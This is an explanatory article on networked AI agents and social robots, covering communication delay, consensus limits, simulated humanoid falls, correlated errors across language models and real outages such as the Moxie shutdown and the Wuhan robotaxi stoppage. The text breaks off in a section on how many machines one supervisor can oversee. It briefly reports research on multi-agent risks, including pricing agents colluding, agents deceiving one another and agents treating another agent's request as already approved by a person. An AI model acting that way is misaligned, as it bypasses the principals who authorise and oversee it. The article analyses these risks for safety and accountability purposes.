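# Networks of autonomous AI systems and social robots: how links between machines change safety and accountability

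## Agents, social robots and the links between them

Networks of autonomous AI systems and social robots are groups of machines that work for people or among them and exchange information with one another. They range from software agents that edit the same company calendar to humanoid robots that carry a car part together. Connecting machines lets them divide work and share what they have learned. It also lets a fault in one machine spread to another, and when someone is harmed, it can be hard to establish how each machine, maker or operator contributed.

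An *agent* is an AI system that works through a task over several steps without a person directing each one. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the research organisation Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes this as a loop in which the system plans, acts with the tools it has, observes the outcome and starts again. In the agents it covers, a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots, does the planning, while other software turns the LLM's text into actions and feeds back the results. A self-driving car is also an agent because it runs the same kind of loop, but a program that answers one question and stops is not.

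A *social robot* is a physical robot designed to interact with people in settings such as homes, care facilities, schools or shops. This definition excludes on-screen characters and robots that interact only with other robots. Some social robots are not agents because human operators control them remotely, often without the user knowing.

A *link* is any channel through which one machine's output becomes another machine's input. It may be direct, such as a message, or indirect, such as a file that both machines read and write. Links are densest inside a *fleet*, a group of machines that one operator runs and that usually share software, servers and supervisors.

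### What crosses a link

*Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on connected humanoids and illustrates it with an imagined car factory. Several of the examples here come from that factory.

| What crosses | Example | What must be true for safe use |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | A humanoid detects a pallet in an aisle and alerts robots whose routes pass through it | The pallet is still there |
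| Requests | A robot that cannot reach a part asks the planner to reassign the task | The limit is real and another machine can do the job |
| Plans | Two humanoids reserve a narrow aisle for different times | Both work from the same version of the plan |
| Learned skills | One robot's way of seating a difficult clip goes into an update for the fleet | The skill suits the receiving robot's hands and joints |
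| Personal information | A robot sends sensor data about its surroundings to an outside server | The people nearby agreed to it |
| Authority to act | A remote supervisor approves a departure from the plan | The approval covers this action and came from someone entitled to give it |

These messages differ greatly in size and urgency. Two humanoids carrying a heavy module together exchange step timing and hand forces many times a second, because a late message can upset their balance. A skill update can wait until the end of the shift, but it may be very large. Learning While Deploying, a system that its developers tested on sixteen two-armed robots, sent the complete control model to every robot with each update. The developers did not report how much traffic this caused.

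A robot can send personal information out of a room without anyone there noticing. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), a study of the commercial Unitree G1, documents persistent connections that send the robot's state and sensor data to external servers without the user's explicit consent.

It is even harder to see who authorised an action. An agent can ask another agent to act on its behalf, and Reid and colleagues note that the receiving agent tends to treat the request as already approved. The *principal*, the human or organisation on whose authority the agent acts, may never have approved it.

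### Three ways to connect machines

Machines can message each other directly. In a robot-soccer system that Yi and colleagues demonstrated in real matches, each humanoid used its own walking planner to estimate how long it needed to reach the ball and broadcast the estimate about once a second. The robot with the shortest time became the attacker. Such a team has no central machine whose loss would stop it. In simulations of humanoid players, Nadiri and Rad found that a decentralised method of assigning roles maintained its performance even when more than half of the messages were lost. However, every machine has to reach agreement with the others, which LLM agents do rather badly. Chen and colleagues found that, without a central planner, the agents spent many rounds of dialogue repeating similar proposals.

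A central planner removes most of that talk by collecting reports from the machines, deciding who does what and sending out assignments. In COHERENT, one such system, robots report progress and failures to a central LLM, which revises the plan. COHERENT succeeded in 97.5% of simulated tasks, against 75% when its designers withheld the record of what had already happened. The planner therefore depends heavily on the machines' reports, and it can also miss conflicts between the actions it assigns. Chen and colleagues got their best results on all four simulated tasks from a hybrid in which a central planner proposed a plan and each robot checked its own part, though the checking required more calls to the model.

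Machines that share a cloud service may never communicate directly. They upload data to a server and download maps, models or instructions built from all the machines' data. OpenBot-Fleet pooled images from 72 wheeled robots in different homes to train one shared model for recognising floors, which improved the robots' perception in places they had not seen before. Each robot therefore relied on images from other households. Remote computing also reduces the load on a robot's own processor, but it helps only when uploading, processing and downloading together take less time than doing the work on board. Nguyen and colleagues therefore argue that balance control has to stay on the robot.

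Real systems mix all of these. In the imagined factory, two robots that carry a load are directly connected, a fleet manager hands out tasks, and a nearby server distributes new skills overnight.

### From remote control to fleets

Networked robots developed from telerobots, remotely controlled machines that trained experts used under the sea, in space and for defusing bombs, according to Song, Tanwani and Goldberg's *Networked, Cloud and Fog Robotics* (2025). *Networked Robots*, a technical committee page of the IEEE Society of Robotics and Automation, defines a networked robot as a robotic device connected to a communications network, and separates robots that human supervisors operate from autonomous ones. The editorial *Network Robot Systems* dates its field to 2004. The field began with robots connected over the internet and widened to include robots that share sensor readings with other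 robots and with people. Around 2010, researchers in cloud robotics began moving computation and knowledge onto remote servers. The European RoboEarth project (2009 to 2013) built a shared store of maps, object models and task descriptions. In *Towards Robotic Things in Society* (2019), Loke imagined "societies" of robots, including one that would clean an aged-care facility and, to an extent, look after its residents.

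Humanoids have since shipped in large numbers. The market-research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the year so far, with most of the growth in parks, shops and other public places, according to *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), from the Chinese financial site East Money (东方财富网). The Chinese maker AgiBot says it had produced 20,000 by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). If trials succeed, GXO and Apptronik plan to put up to 1,000 humanoids into warehouses over four years, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

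None of these figures measures how many robots exchange anything with one another. Software agents now have common protocols for doing so, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent-to-Agent, but adoption lags. Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and start-ups, and found that organisations rarely connected agents on purpose in mid-2026. The main exception was coding tools that start several agents to work on parts of one job. Other connections arose by accident, through shared documents and calendars.

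### A missed dose in a care home

Suppose a care home uses three machines from three companies. A scheduling agent changes the time of a resident's medicine. The delivery robot still has the old time and wrongly reports the dose as given. A companion robot repeats this to the nurse, and the resident misses the dose.

The case is invented, but its parts are ordinary. The delivery robot never received the new time, so it acted on *stale information*, which was true when sent but no longer true when used. The connection between the delivery robot and the companion robot worked as designed but carried a false statement. A faster network would have helped with the outdated time but not with the false report.

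### A taxonomy of failures

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate. *Miscoordination* is a failure to cooperate among agents that have the same goal. *Conflict* is the same failure among agents whose goals differ. *Collusion* is unwanted cooperation, for example between the pricing systems of competing sellers.

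They then list seven risk factors, conditions under which these failures can arise largely regardless of what the agents are trying to achieve:

- **Information asymmetries:** some agents have information that others lack, which can lead to miscoordination, deception or conflict.
- **Network effects:** a small change in the agents, or in who is connected to whom, can change the behaviour of the whole group.
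- **Selection pressures:** training, and the choices of those who deploy and use agents, can favour undesirable behaviour.
- **Destabilising dynamics:** agents that adapt to one another can produce feedback loops and become unpredictable.
- **Commitment and trust:** without credible promises or reputations, agents and people can miss outcomes that would benefit both sides.
- **Emergent agency:** harmless systems can, in combination, show goals or capabilities that none of them has alone.
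- **Multi-agent security:** groups of agents create new kinds of attack and new weak points.

All three machines in the care home have the same goal, getting the medicine to the resident on time, so miscoordination is the nearest label. An information asymmetry explains the old time, and network effects, which for Hammond and colleagues include the propagation of errors, explain how the false report spread. Miscoordination fits the false report itself less well, since that looks like a plain malfunction. Hammond and colleagues allow for such cases, noting that the critical feature of some multi-agent risks is the agents' general incompetence or vulnerability rather than their objectives. They also say that the risk factors overlap and may be incomplete. The taxonomy is more useful as a checklist for examining an accident than as a way to assign it to a single category.

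### Who has authority over both ends

Whether anyone can prevent or repair a failure depends a good deal on who controls the linked machines. Reid and colleagues distinguish three *governance tiers* by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under **singular governance**, one organisation deploys every agent and can inspect, change or stop all of them. An internal system for processing insurance claims is one example. The organisation trusts its agents because it knows where they came from. But agents that are safe individually can still pass on errors or reinforce each other's mistakes, so the system as a whole may not be safe.

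**Federated governance** begins when several organisations deploy agents under rules they have all accepted. The organisations may have negotiated the rules themselves, or a mediating party such as a marketplace may have set them. Each organisation governs only its own agents, so it has to rely on the common framework to establish trust, keep records and put things right.

**Open environments** have no central authority. Nobody vouches for the other parties an agent meets, so the agent should distrust them by default, verify what it can, and limit the harm that anything unverified could do. Participants can adopt common standards voluntarily, but nobody can impose them on everyone.

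Each tier has the risks of the one before it and adds its own. An organisation's tier depends on how it chooses to deploy its agents, regardless of how capable they are.

If each company controls its own machine's software and logs, the care home is not under singular governance, though it may believe it is because all three machines work in its building. The home could create a federated arrangement by writing common rules into its three contracts, such as a single authoritative medicine schedule and a duty to hand over records after an incident. If it only connects the three products, the machines have almost no common governance. Reid and colleagues limit their analysis to LLM-based agents and do not claim that it generalises. Applying their tiers to robots, as here, seems fair because the tiers depend on who has authority and hardly at all on the kind of machine.

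### Safety, accountability and liability

*Safety* concerns the harm itself: how likely a resident is to miss a dose, and how badly a missed dose would hurt them. *Accountability* is the duty of a person or organisation to explain an outcome and face its consequences. *Liability* is the legal obligation to pay compensation or bear some other legal consequence. Hammond and colleagues also separate the three, placing correlated failures under safety, the diffusion of accountability under ethics and liability for harm under governance.

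They do not always occur together in practice. If the nurse discovers the mistake in time for the resident to take the medicine, nobody is hurt, but the home may still owe the family an explanation. A court could also order one of the manufacturers to pay even if nobody at the home has explained why staff relied on a robot's report of whether a resident had taken a drug.

Accountability and liability both depend on *attribution*, which means establishing which machines, people and organisations causally contributed to an outcome. Reid and colleagues observe that with a single agent, this is mostly a matter of keeping records. With several agents, investigators may have to reconstruct the chain of events afterwards, and some outcomes have no single point of failure. Even a complete reconstruction may show only that many parties each contributed a little, which philosophers call the *problem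 of many hands*.

### How thin the evidence is

Few experiments resemble the care-home case, and a survey by Nguyen and colleagues found few studies of social interaction with more than one humanoid. Research on how robots infer people's intentions, or make their own movements easy to read, mainly uses robot arms and simulations. Studies with physical humanoids cover gestures, physical contact, navigation and remote operation, and most involve a single robot. In one of the closer precedents, by Nicolescu and colleagues, a Baxter and a PR2 robot inferred a person's current task from hand movements and exchanged task status to avoid duplicating work. The system had no method for handling cases where the two robots inferred different intentions. According to the survey, how trust develops when people deal with several humanoids is also largely unexplored.

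In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe two experiments in which pairs of small physical humanoids carried a stretcher while exchanging messages. Their statement that researchers have tested none of the communication mechanisms they reviewed on a physical humanoid is therefore slightly too strong. McGill and Lee's pair kept their steps synchronised to within about five milliseconds but still fell after 15.5 seconds on average. The other experiment, by Wen and colleagues, did not measure network delay. Only two studies in the survey report humanoids falling when communication is late, and both used simulated robots. Nguyen and colleagues also found no simulator, dataset or benchmark that combines humanoid bodies, several machines, realistic network conditions, physical interaction between the machines and the presence of people.

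Nguyen and colleagues therefore grade results by what was tested, from physical humanoids through simulated humanoids and other robots, physical or simulated, down to abstract agents with no body. A software experiment cannot show whether a walking robot will stay upright when a message is late. Research on balance, in turn, does not apply to the many social robots that roll on wheels or sit on a table and can simply stop when a connection drops. Findings about software agents may apply to social robots better, because a companion robot that repeats an unchecked report is doing much the same thing as an LLM agent that accepts another agent's text as fact. Software experiments alone cannot establish how often this would happen with real robots, real residents and a busy nurse.

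## What happens when messages arrive late

Information can become outdated even when every component works and nobody has altered a message, as the medicine time did in the care home.

### How true information becomes stale

Engineers measure how stale a machine's information is by its age, which *The Age of Information* (2016) defines as the current time minus the time stamp on the newest update the machine has received. If a robot reports a walking person's position once a second and each report takes 0.1 seconds to arrive, the information is 0.1 seconds old on arrival and reaches 1.1 seconds old just before the next report replaces it. *On The Age Of Information In Status Update Systems With Packet Management* (Costa, Codreanu and Ephremides, 2015) calls this maximum the *peak age*. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second would move about 1.65 metres in that time.

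A constant delay makes every report older by the same amount, and a receiver that knows the delay can partly correct for it. *Jitter*, which is variation in the delay, makes that correction unreliable and can make reports arrive out of order. Loss is worse in this example because one missing report lets the age of the receiver's latest information reach 2.1 seconds.

Sending updates more often helps only up to a point. If updates enter a network faster than it can carry them, they queue, and the receiver gets a steady stream of old reports over a link that looks busy and healthy. When the newest report makes the earlier ones unnecessary, it is better for the sender to drop the queued reports and send only the newest.

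Some systems reduce network traffic by sending a message only when something changes. The receiver then cannot tell whether nothing has changed or the link is down, which is one reason for robots to also send short status messages at regular intervals.

### Why a walking robot has less time

How much delay a machine can tolerate depends on what it does with the information. Nguyen and colleagues give the rates for two humanoid control systems. In GR00T N1, the part that interprets images and instructions runs 10 times a second, and the part that generates movements runs 120 times a second. Helix, from the company Figure AI, generates movements 200 times a second and adjusts the joints about 1,000 times a second. A delay of 50 milliseconds (ms) lasts half a cycle of GR00T N1's interpretation, six cycles of its movement generation, and about 50 cycles of Helix's joint adjustment.

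A wheeled robot that stops receiving messages can usually brake and stand still, but a walking robot can't always stop immediately. It stays upright by keeping a balance point, which depends on its weight and motion, within the area its feet support, and that area changes with every step. If a correction fails to arrive while one foot is in the air, the robot may fall before the next one comes. Even a robot that is balancing well may have to step in place before it can stop.

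Late messages are dangerous for software agents when they cause an agent to act on old information and the action is hard to undo, such as a payment. A delay of a few seconds often makes no difference to their tasks, and they have no body to keep balanced.

### A delay limit for machines that average

Delay can also stop a group from agreeing. In one common method, every robot holds a number, such as a heading, and continuously moves it towards the numbers of its neighbours, the robots linked to it. *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray, 2007) gives the rule that a robot's number changes at a rate equal to the sum of the differences between its neighbours' numbers and its own. If messages arrive without delay and two-way links join all the robots into one network, the robots settle on the average of their starting numbers.

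Olfati-Saber and Murray (2004), in *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays*, analysed what happens when the robots act on differences that are τ seconds old. They reach agreement only if

τ < π/(2λ),

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian matrix.

The Laplacian is a square table with one row and one column for each robot. The diagonal holds each robot's number of links. Every other entry is −1 if the two robots share a link and 0 otherwise. Multiplying this table by the robots' current numbers and reversing the sign gives the correction each robot should make. The multiplication scales certain patterns of disagreement without changing their shape, and the scaling factor for each pattern is an eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue belongs to the pattern that the network corrects most strongly. In a ring of 20 robots, neighbours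 in this pattern alternate above and below the average.

The more strongly robots correct their differences, the less delay they can tolerate. A robot that acts on old differences keeps correcting after the gap has closed, overshoots and has to come back. For a single pattern of size y, the rule becomes y′(t) = −λy(t − τ), where λ is the strength of the correction and τ is the delay. The shortest delay that allows a steady swing is τ = π/(2λ), a quarter of the swing's cycle. Swings die out below that delay and grow above it.

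The table below assumes unit link weights, so a difference of one unit across a link produces a correction of one unit per second. The last column uses the second-smallest eigenvalue, which Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray identify as the measure of how fast a network reaches agreement.

| Network | Links | Largest eigenvalue | Delay limit | Time for the slowest disagreement to shrink by 63%, without delay |
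|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 robots, all linked to each other | 10 | 5 | 0.31 s | 0.2 s |
| 20 robots, all linked to each other | 190 | 20 | 0.08 s | 0.05 s |
| 20 robots in a ring | 20 | 4 | 0.39 s | 10 s |
| 20 robots in a ring, each linked to the nearest four | 40 | 6.24 | 0.25 s | 2 s |
| 20 robots, 19 of them linked only to a central one | 19 | 20 | 0.08 s | 1 s |

The simple ring tolerates five times as much delay as the fully connected group but takes about 200 times as long to agree. The number of links is a poor guide to the delay limit, because the network with a central robot has only 19 links yet tolerates no more delay than the one with 190. *Distributed Decision Through Self-Synchronizing Sensor Networks in the Presence of Propagation Delays* (2007) concludes that networks with hubs are fragile under this rule. A designer can get a safe estimate of the limit without calculating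 eigenvalues, because λ is never more than twice the number of links the most connected robot has.

These limits for groups of 5 and 20 robots depend on how strong the robots' corrections are. Halving the strength of every correction doubles the delay the group can tolerate, but also halves the speed at which the robots reach agreement.

The model also assumes that each robot compares its neighbours' old numbers with an equally old copy of its own, although a real robot usually has its own state at once. Moreau (2004), in *Stability of Continuous-Time Distributed Consensus Algorithms*, proved that when only the neighbours' numbers are late, the group still converges however long the delay. A rule that uses each robot's current state can therefore avoid the 0.08-second limit. The value the group settles on need not be the average of the starting values, which matters more if the robots are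 combining measurements than if they only need to face the same way.

The formula also simplifies real teams by assuming that every link has the same constant delay and that the network does not change. *Average consensus problems in networks of agents with delayed communications* (Bliman and Ferrari-Trecate, 2005) extends the analysis to delays that vary over time and differ between links. *Network Synchronization in a Noisy Environment with Time Delays* (Hunt, Korniss and Szymanski, 2010) adds random disturbances, which keep the machines from ever agreeing exactly. The formula also ignores momentum, which prevents robots from changing speed instantly. *First and Second Order Consensus with Constant Uniform Delays* (2023) gives separate delay limits for systems with momentum. The formula does not describe LLM agents that negotiate in text, because they do not continuously average anything.

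### Simulated humanoids that fell

Two experiments connect late messages to falls. Both moved control of the robot's whole body to a remote computer, which saves weight and power on the robot. Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling Remote Whole-Body Control with 5G Edge Computing*, note that a high-end graphics processor draws more than 250 watts, while the four-legged robot ANYmal carries a battery of about 650 watt-hours. The processor alone would empty that battery in about two and a half hours.

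Zhu and colleagues simulated Romeo, a humanoid with 37 degrees of freedom, and compared two ways of controlling it. In the purely remote version, a server calculated every command, and the robot repeated the last command if the next was late. In the assisted version, the server sent only the part of the solution that took a lot of computing and changed slowly. The robot combined the latest copy of that part with its own fresh measurements, a step that took little computing. It also solved the full problem on board around each change of supporting foot.

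The team first applied constant delays. It then simulated a 5G radio link in a factory and in a burning building, with 100 different delay records for each. In the factory, large metal and stone obstacles rarely blocked the signal, but they did so for up to 389 ms. Smaller obstacles in the burning building blocked it often, but the delay never exceeded 91 ms.

| Test | Purely remote | With local assistance |
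|---|---|---|
| Longest constant delay without a fall, balancing | 40 ms | 90 ms |
| Longest constant delay without a fall, walking | 3 ms | 25 ms |
| Successful walks, factory | 0% | 85% |
| Successful walks, burning building | 0% | 100% |

Delays affected standing far less than walking. Even the purely remote robot kept its balance in 98% of the factory trials, although each balancing trial included a push. The walking results also suggest that a few long gaps do more damage than many short ones, so the average delay is a poor predictor of whether a robot will stay upright.

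In *O-RACES*, Wagner and Wietfeld (2026) controlled simulated robots over a real radio network. Up to 16 virtual Unitree H1 humanoids crossed uneven ground, each with its own physical modem. Every 6.67 ms, each robot sent its sensor readings through a base station to a server, which returned the joint commands. They tested each setting in 16 runs of 60 seconds.

With ordinary *reactive scheduling*, a modem must request permission from the base station before sending data. The typical delay from robot to server was about 15 ms, but the slowest 1% of messages took 52 ms or more. Up to 43.8% of the robots fell. With *proactive scheduling*, the base station predicts when a robot will need to send data and grants permission in advance. This cut the typical delay to 6.3–7.6 ms. No robots fell in groups of up to eight, and 1.6% fell in the group of 16.

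The 43.8% fall rate comes from the runs with two robots, so it probably represents 14 falls in 32 attempts. The second robot started at the same difficult spot in every run. With eight robots, the rate was 31.2%. The robots faced the same ground under both kinds of scheduling, so the comparison between the two is still fair, but the percentages do not predict how often humanoids would fall elsewhere.

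In both experiments, the late messages travelled between each humanoid and its remote controller, not between humanoids. The falls therefore show the danger of controlling a robot's balance over a network, but don't show that a robot with its own balance control would fall because a teammate's message was late.

### Expiry times

A receiver can avoid acting on stale information if each message carries the time of the measurement and the period for which it remains valid. The receiver subtracts the time stamp from the current time and discards the message if the result exceeds that period. This requires the sender's and receiver's clocks to agree. The sender also should not automatically resend a lost message, because the repeat may arrive too late to be useful and delay newer data. Zhu and colleagues chose a transmission method that does not resend lost messages for this reason.

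The right validity period depends on how fast the facts can change and how much error the task allows. If a robot must know a person's position to within 0.3 metres and the person may walk at 1.5 metres per second, a report expires after 0.2 seconds. A map of the walls may stay valid for months. Machines stop needlessly if the period is too short and accept stale information if it is too long. Nguyen and colleagues find that researchers have yet to establish how long information about humanoids, such as planned footsteps and contact forces, stays valid.

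An expiry time limits how old a message can be, but the message can become false before it expires. If a robot stumbles, for example, the footsteps it announced a moment earlier may no longer be valid. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend recording each commitment's source and scope as well as its expiry time, so that a robot can withdraw the affected part of a plan and leave the rest in place.

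### Local fallback and its limits

When a message expires and no newer one arrives, the machine needs a local fallback, which is safe behaviour it can carry out alone. A wheeled robot might brake, and a software agent might hold a payment and ask a person. Nguyen and colleagues call the protection that remains without any network the *per-robot safety floor*. For a humanoid, it includes on-board balance, limits on the force it can apply to people, software that blocks unsafe commands, and a way of falling that reduces damage. They argue that every network-dependent function should fall back to this floor.

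A machine with a good fallback can still fail when messages arrive late. In the burning-building test, local assistance raised the success rate for walking from zero to 100%, but in the factory the same method failed in 15% of walks. The robot was combining fresh measurements with an old solution from the server, so the fallback relied on stale information during a long gap.

A defender of the objection can reply that this was only a partial fallback, and that a robot should do all its balancing on board. This is a good reply, because Zhu and colleagues found that a slow processor could solve the full problem in under 3 ms, and their simulated robot could walk with solutions up to 25 ms late. Complete local balance control therefore looks feasible, at least for the slow, planned steps they tested, and it would remove the cause of the falls in both experiments.

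One robot's late response can make another fall, even when the two are linked only by an object they are carrying and not by a network. Nguyen and colleagues describe a simulation by Wu and colleagues in which two humanoids carried an object and the follower sensed the leader's movement only through the forces in its arms. The follower had to step within about 0.72 seconds to keep the pair stable. It started walking after about 1.3 seconds, and the leader fell.

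A fallback also works only if something triggers it. A robot can detect that messages have stopped, but it cannot distinguish an outdated message from a current one if the message arrives promptly and has no expiry time. Even when the fallback starts, the robot's safe state may be a poor outcome for the people who depend on it. A delivery robot that stops when its connection drops will not run into anyone, but it may block a corridor, and the resident still does not have the medicine.

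## Shared models, servers and supervisors that fail for many machines at once

A delivery robot that loses its connection may block one corridor. If the cause is a server going down, every robot that relies on that server loses its connection at the same time, and none can cover for the others. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when several machines fail together because they depend on the same thing. Unlike a cascade, in which one machine's failure brings down the next, it can happen even if the machines never exchange messages.

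Rausand and Lundteigen's lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, distinguish the root cause of a failure from the *coupling factor*, the property that exposes several machines to that cause, such as the same software, location or maintenance staff. An operator can therefore reduce the risk of shared failures by making the root cause less likely or by limiting what the machines have in common.

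### The beta-factor model

K. N. Fleming introduced the most widely used model of these failures in 1975. It divides a machine's failures into those that are independent and those that have a shared cause. The *beta factor*, β, is the fraction of all the machine's failures that have a shared cause.

Suppose each of three robots has a 0.01 chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail that day is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If β is 0.1, a tenth of each robot's failures come from a shared cause that stops all three, so the chance rises to about 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand.

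| Robots | Chance that all fail, independent failures | Chance that all fail, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |
| 5 | 1 in 10,000,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Adding spare robots beyond the second barely reduces the risk of losing them all, no matter how many are added. Halving β to 0.05 would halve that risk.

β is hard to estimate. Rausand and Lundteigen list three sources for it: expert judgement, checklists and records from use. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, has 37 questions and gives a β between 0.5% and 5% for units that process signals, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and parts such as valves. The one-tenth in the example is therefore at the top of the range for industrial equipment. Critics of the checklist object that many of its questions are ambiguous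 and that nobody has explained its scores. The model also rests on the strong assumption that a shared cause always stops every machine.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Two robots from rival makers may run on the same LLM, or on different LLMs with the same weaknesses. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice questions to measure how often different LLMs make the same mistakes. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking wrong answers at random would have produced 33%. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The comparison with random choice probably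 exaggerates what the models have in common, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

These overlaps weaken any arrangement in which several models vote or check one another. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. Kohli then estimated how many independent voters would be worth as much as the panel:

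effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where n is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. Adding more models of the same kind could never raise it above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The best single model did about as well as the panel on one set of questions and better on two others. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, however, and people often disagree about these questions, so some of the "errors" are readings that a minority of people share.

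Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, converted Kohli's correlation into a beta factor. They assumed an error rate and got about 0.46, roughly ten times the top of the 0.005 to 0.05 range that they take as normal in engineering. With the average error rate that Kohli measured, 32%, their formula gives 0.49. But a beta factor of 0.49 implies that all nine models should be wrong together on about 16% of the questions, and Kohli found 5%. The models evidently share many of their errors in smaller groups, which the beta-factor model does not allow for. The comparison suggests that LLMs are much less independent than industrial sensors, but the 0.46 figure is not reliable enough to use in a safety calculation.

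Counting how often all models fail together is safer than inferring it from correlations between pairs. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) proved that for three or more models, those correlations cannot determine the rate of total failure. In Chen's tests, all 67 models, from 21 providers, failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Voting among the models could not have produced a correct answer to any of the 17. Because there were so few of these problems, the rate would be noticeably lower if a handful of their answer keys were wrong. The format of the questions also matters. When 79 science questions came with a list of possible answers, at least one model always chose correctly. When Chen removed the lists, no model answered 10 of them correctly. An agent at work seldom has a list of answers to choose from, so multiple-choice tests may make a group of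 different models look safer than it is.

### How much a different model helps

Buying models from different families may not stop them from making the same mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested this on 15 open-weight models by reading each model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families (0.26) than in pairs from the same family (0.36). But both models in a mixed pair still accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With a second way of reading the verdicts, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs (8.9% against 8.4%).

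The reason is in the arithmetic. If two models accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between their errors, both accept the same false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Lowering r shrinks only the second term. A checker that is different but less accurate increases the first term, which can leave the user no better off.

Choosing models by their behaviour works somewhat better than choosing them by family. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared how 38 models construct their responses by measuring how well the texts compress together. Groups of five models that differed most on this measure produced about 10% fewer wrong majority votes than equally capable groups.

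The best case for diversity comes from software. In 1986 Knight and Leveson had 27 people independently write the same missile-interception program and found that the programs failed together far more often than chance would predict. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million test inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Even so, a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible trios never failed.

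Those programs had all passed a screening test first. When the members of a group differ widely in quality, voting mainly protects against the worst ones. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, had three LLM agents read official chemical-hazard pages. The best agent never failed in 90 runs, the middle one failed in 7 of 87 and the worst in 30 of 90. Their majority vote failed in 1 of 90. The runs covered only nine substances, so this is thin evidence, but it illustrates why voting is better than picking an agent at random and less appealing to a buyer who already knows which agent is best.

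The three agents also all depend on the component that counts their votes. Tunctürk and colleagues calculated that if this component failed on 5% of tasks, the trio would lose most of its advantage over the middle agent alone.

None of these tests used robots, but they suggest that when a supplier offers a second model as a safeguard, a care home could ask the supplier to run both models on the home's own tasks and count the cases that both get wrong.

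### When the server stops

Moxie was a $799 companion robot for children. In December 2024 its maker, Embodied, announced that it was closing and expected every Moxie to stop working, probably within days, according to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024). Even robots in working order would stop because they depended on cloud services for the language models that produced their conversation and for KidFilter, which checked that each conversation was suitable for children, according to HotHardware's *AI Robot Maker Pulls The Plug*. Embodied was closing because a funding round had fallen through. It refunded only customers who had bought a robot in the previous 30 days, Latin Times reported.

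Owning a second Moxie would not have protected a customer against the maker's closure, and neither would a local fallback that only kept the robot harmless. An editor's note to a January 2025 reprint of DeGeurin's *‘I love you… goodbye’* (2024) mentions a possible open-source restoration. Anyone who moved Moxie's conversation to another server would have to replace the filter as well as the language models, or the robot would talk to children without it. Buyers can reduce the risk from a closure by asking before the purchase which functions would survive it and whether the contract gives customers the right to run the server software themselves.

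A server can also fail while its owner is still in business. On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go (萝卜快跑), a service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in traffic across Wuhan. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, puts the number at about 80 to 100 cars, while the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu gives at least 100. Police reported no injuries. The column describes several rear-end collisions and passengers stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours.

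According to the column, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their "minimal risk" response of stopping where they were. That explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. The police's preliminary finding was a system fault, and Baidu had not disclosed the specific cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

If the column is right, each car's fallback did what its designers intended. Stopping in the lane may be reasonable for one faulty car, but when dozens of cars do it at once on ring roads, they block traffic and the people coming to help. Engineers therefore need to test a fallback with the whole fleet using it at once, as well as on one machine. A draft Chinese national standard, completed in June 2026, would require automated cars to handle lost communication or failed remote assistance with their on-board systems.

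Baidu suspended the service throughout Wuhan the next day. 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported that it was running again in three districts by 3 August. The effects reached beyond Wuhan. China suspended robotaxi permits for several months and restored them in July, according to San Vicente (2026) in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*.

### How many machines one person can supervise

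The stranded passengers in Wuhan also depended on the same staff. One told reporters that the emergency button connected to an operator within about ten seconds. Another said that the system kept cutting off emergency calls and that reaching customer service by phone took more than 20 attempts.

Researchers who study human control of robots call the number of machines that one person can look after the *fan-out*. A simple formula estimates it:

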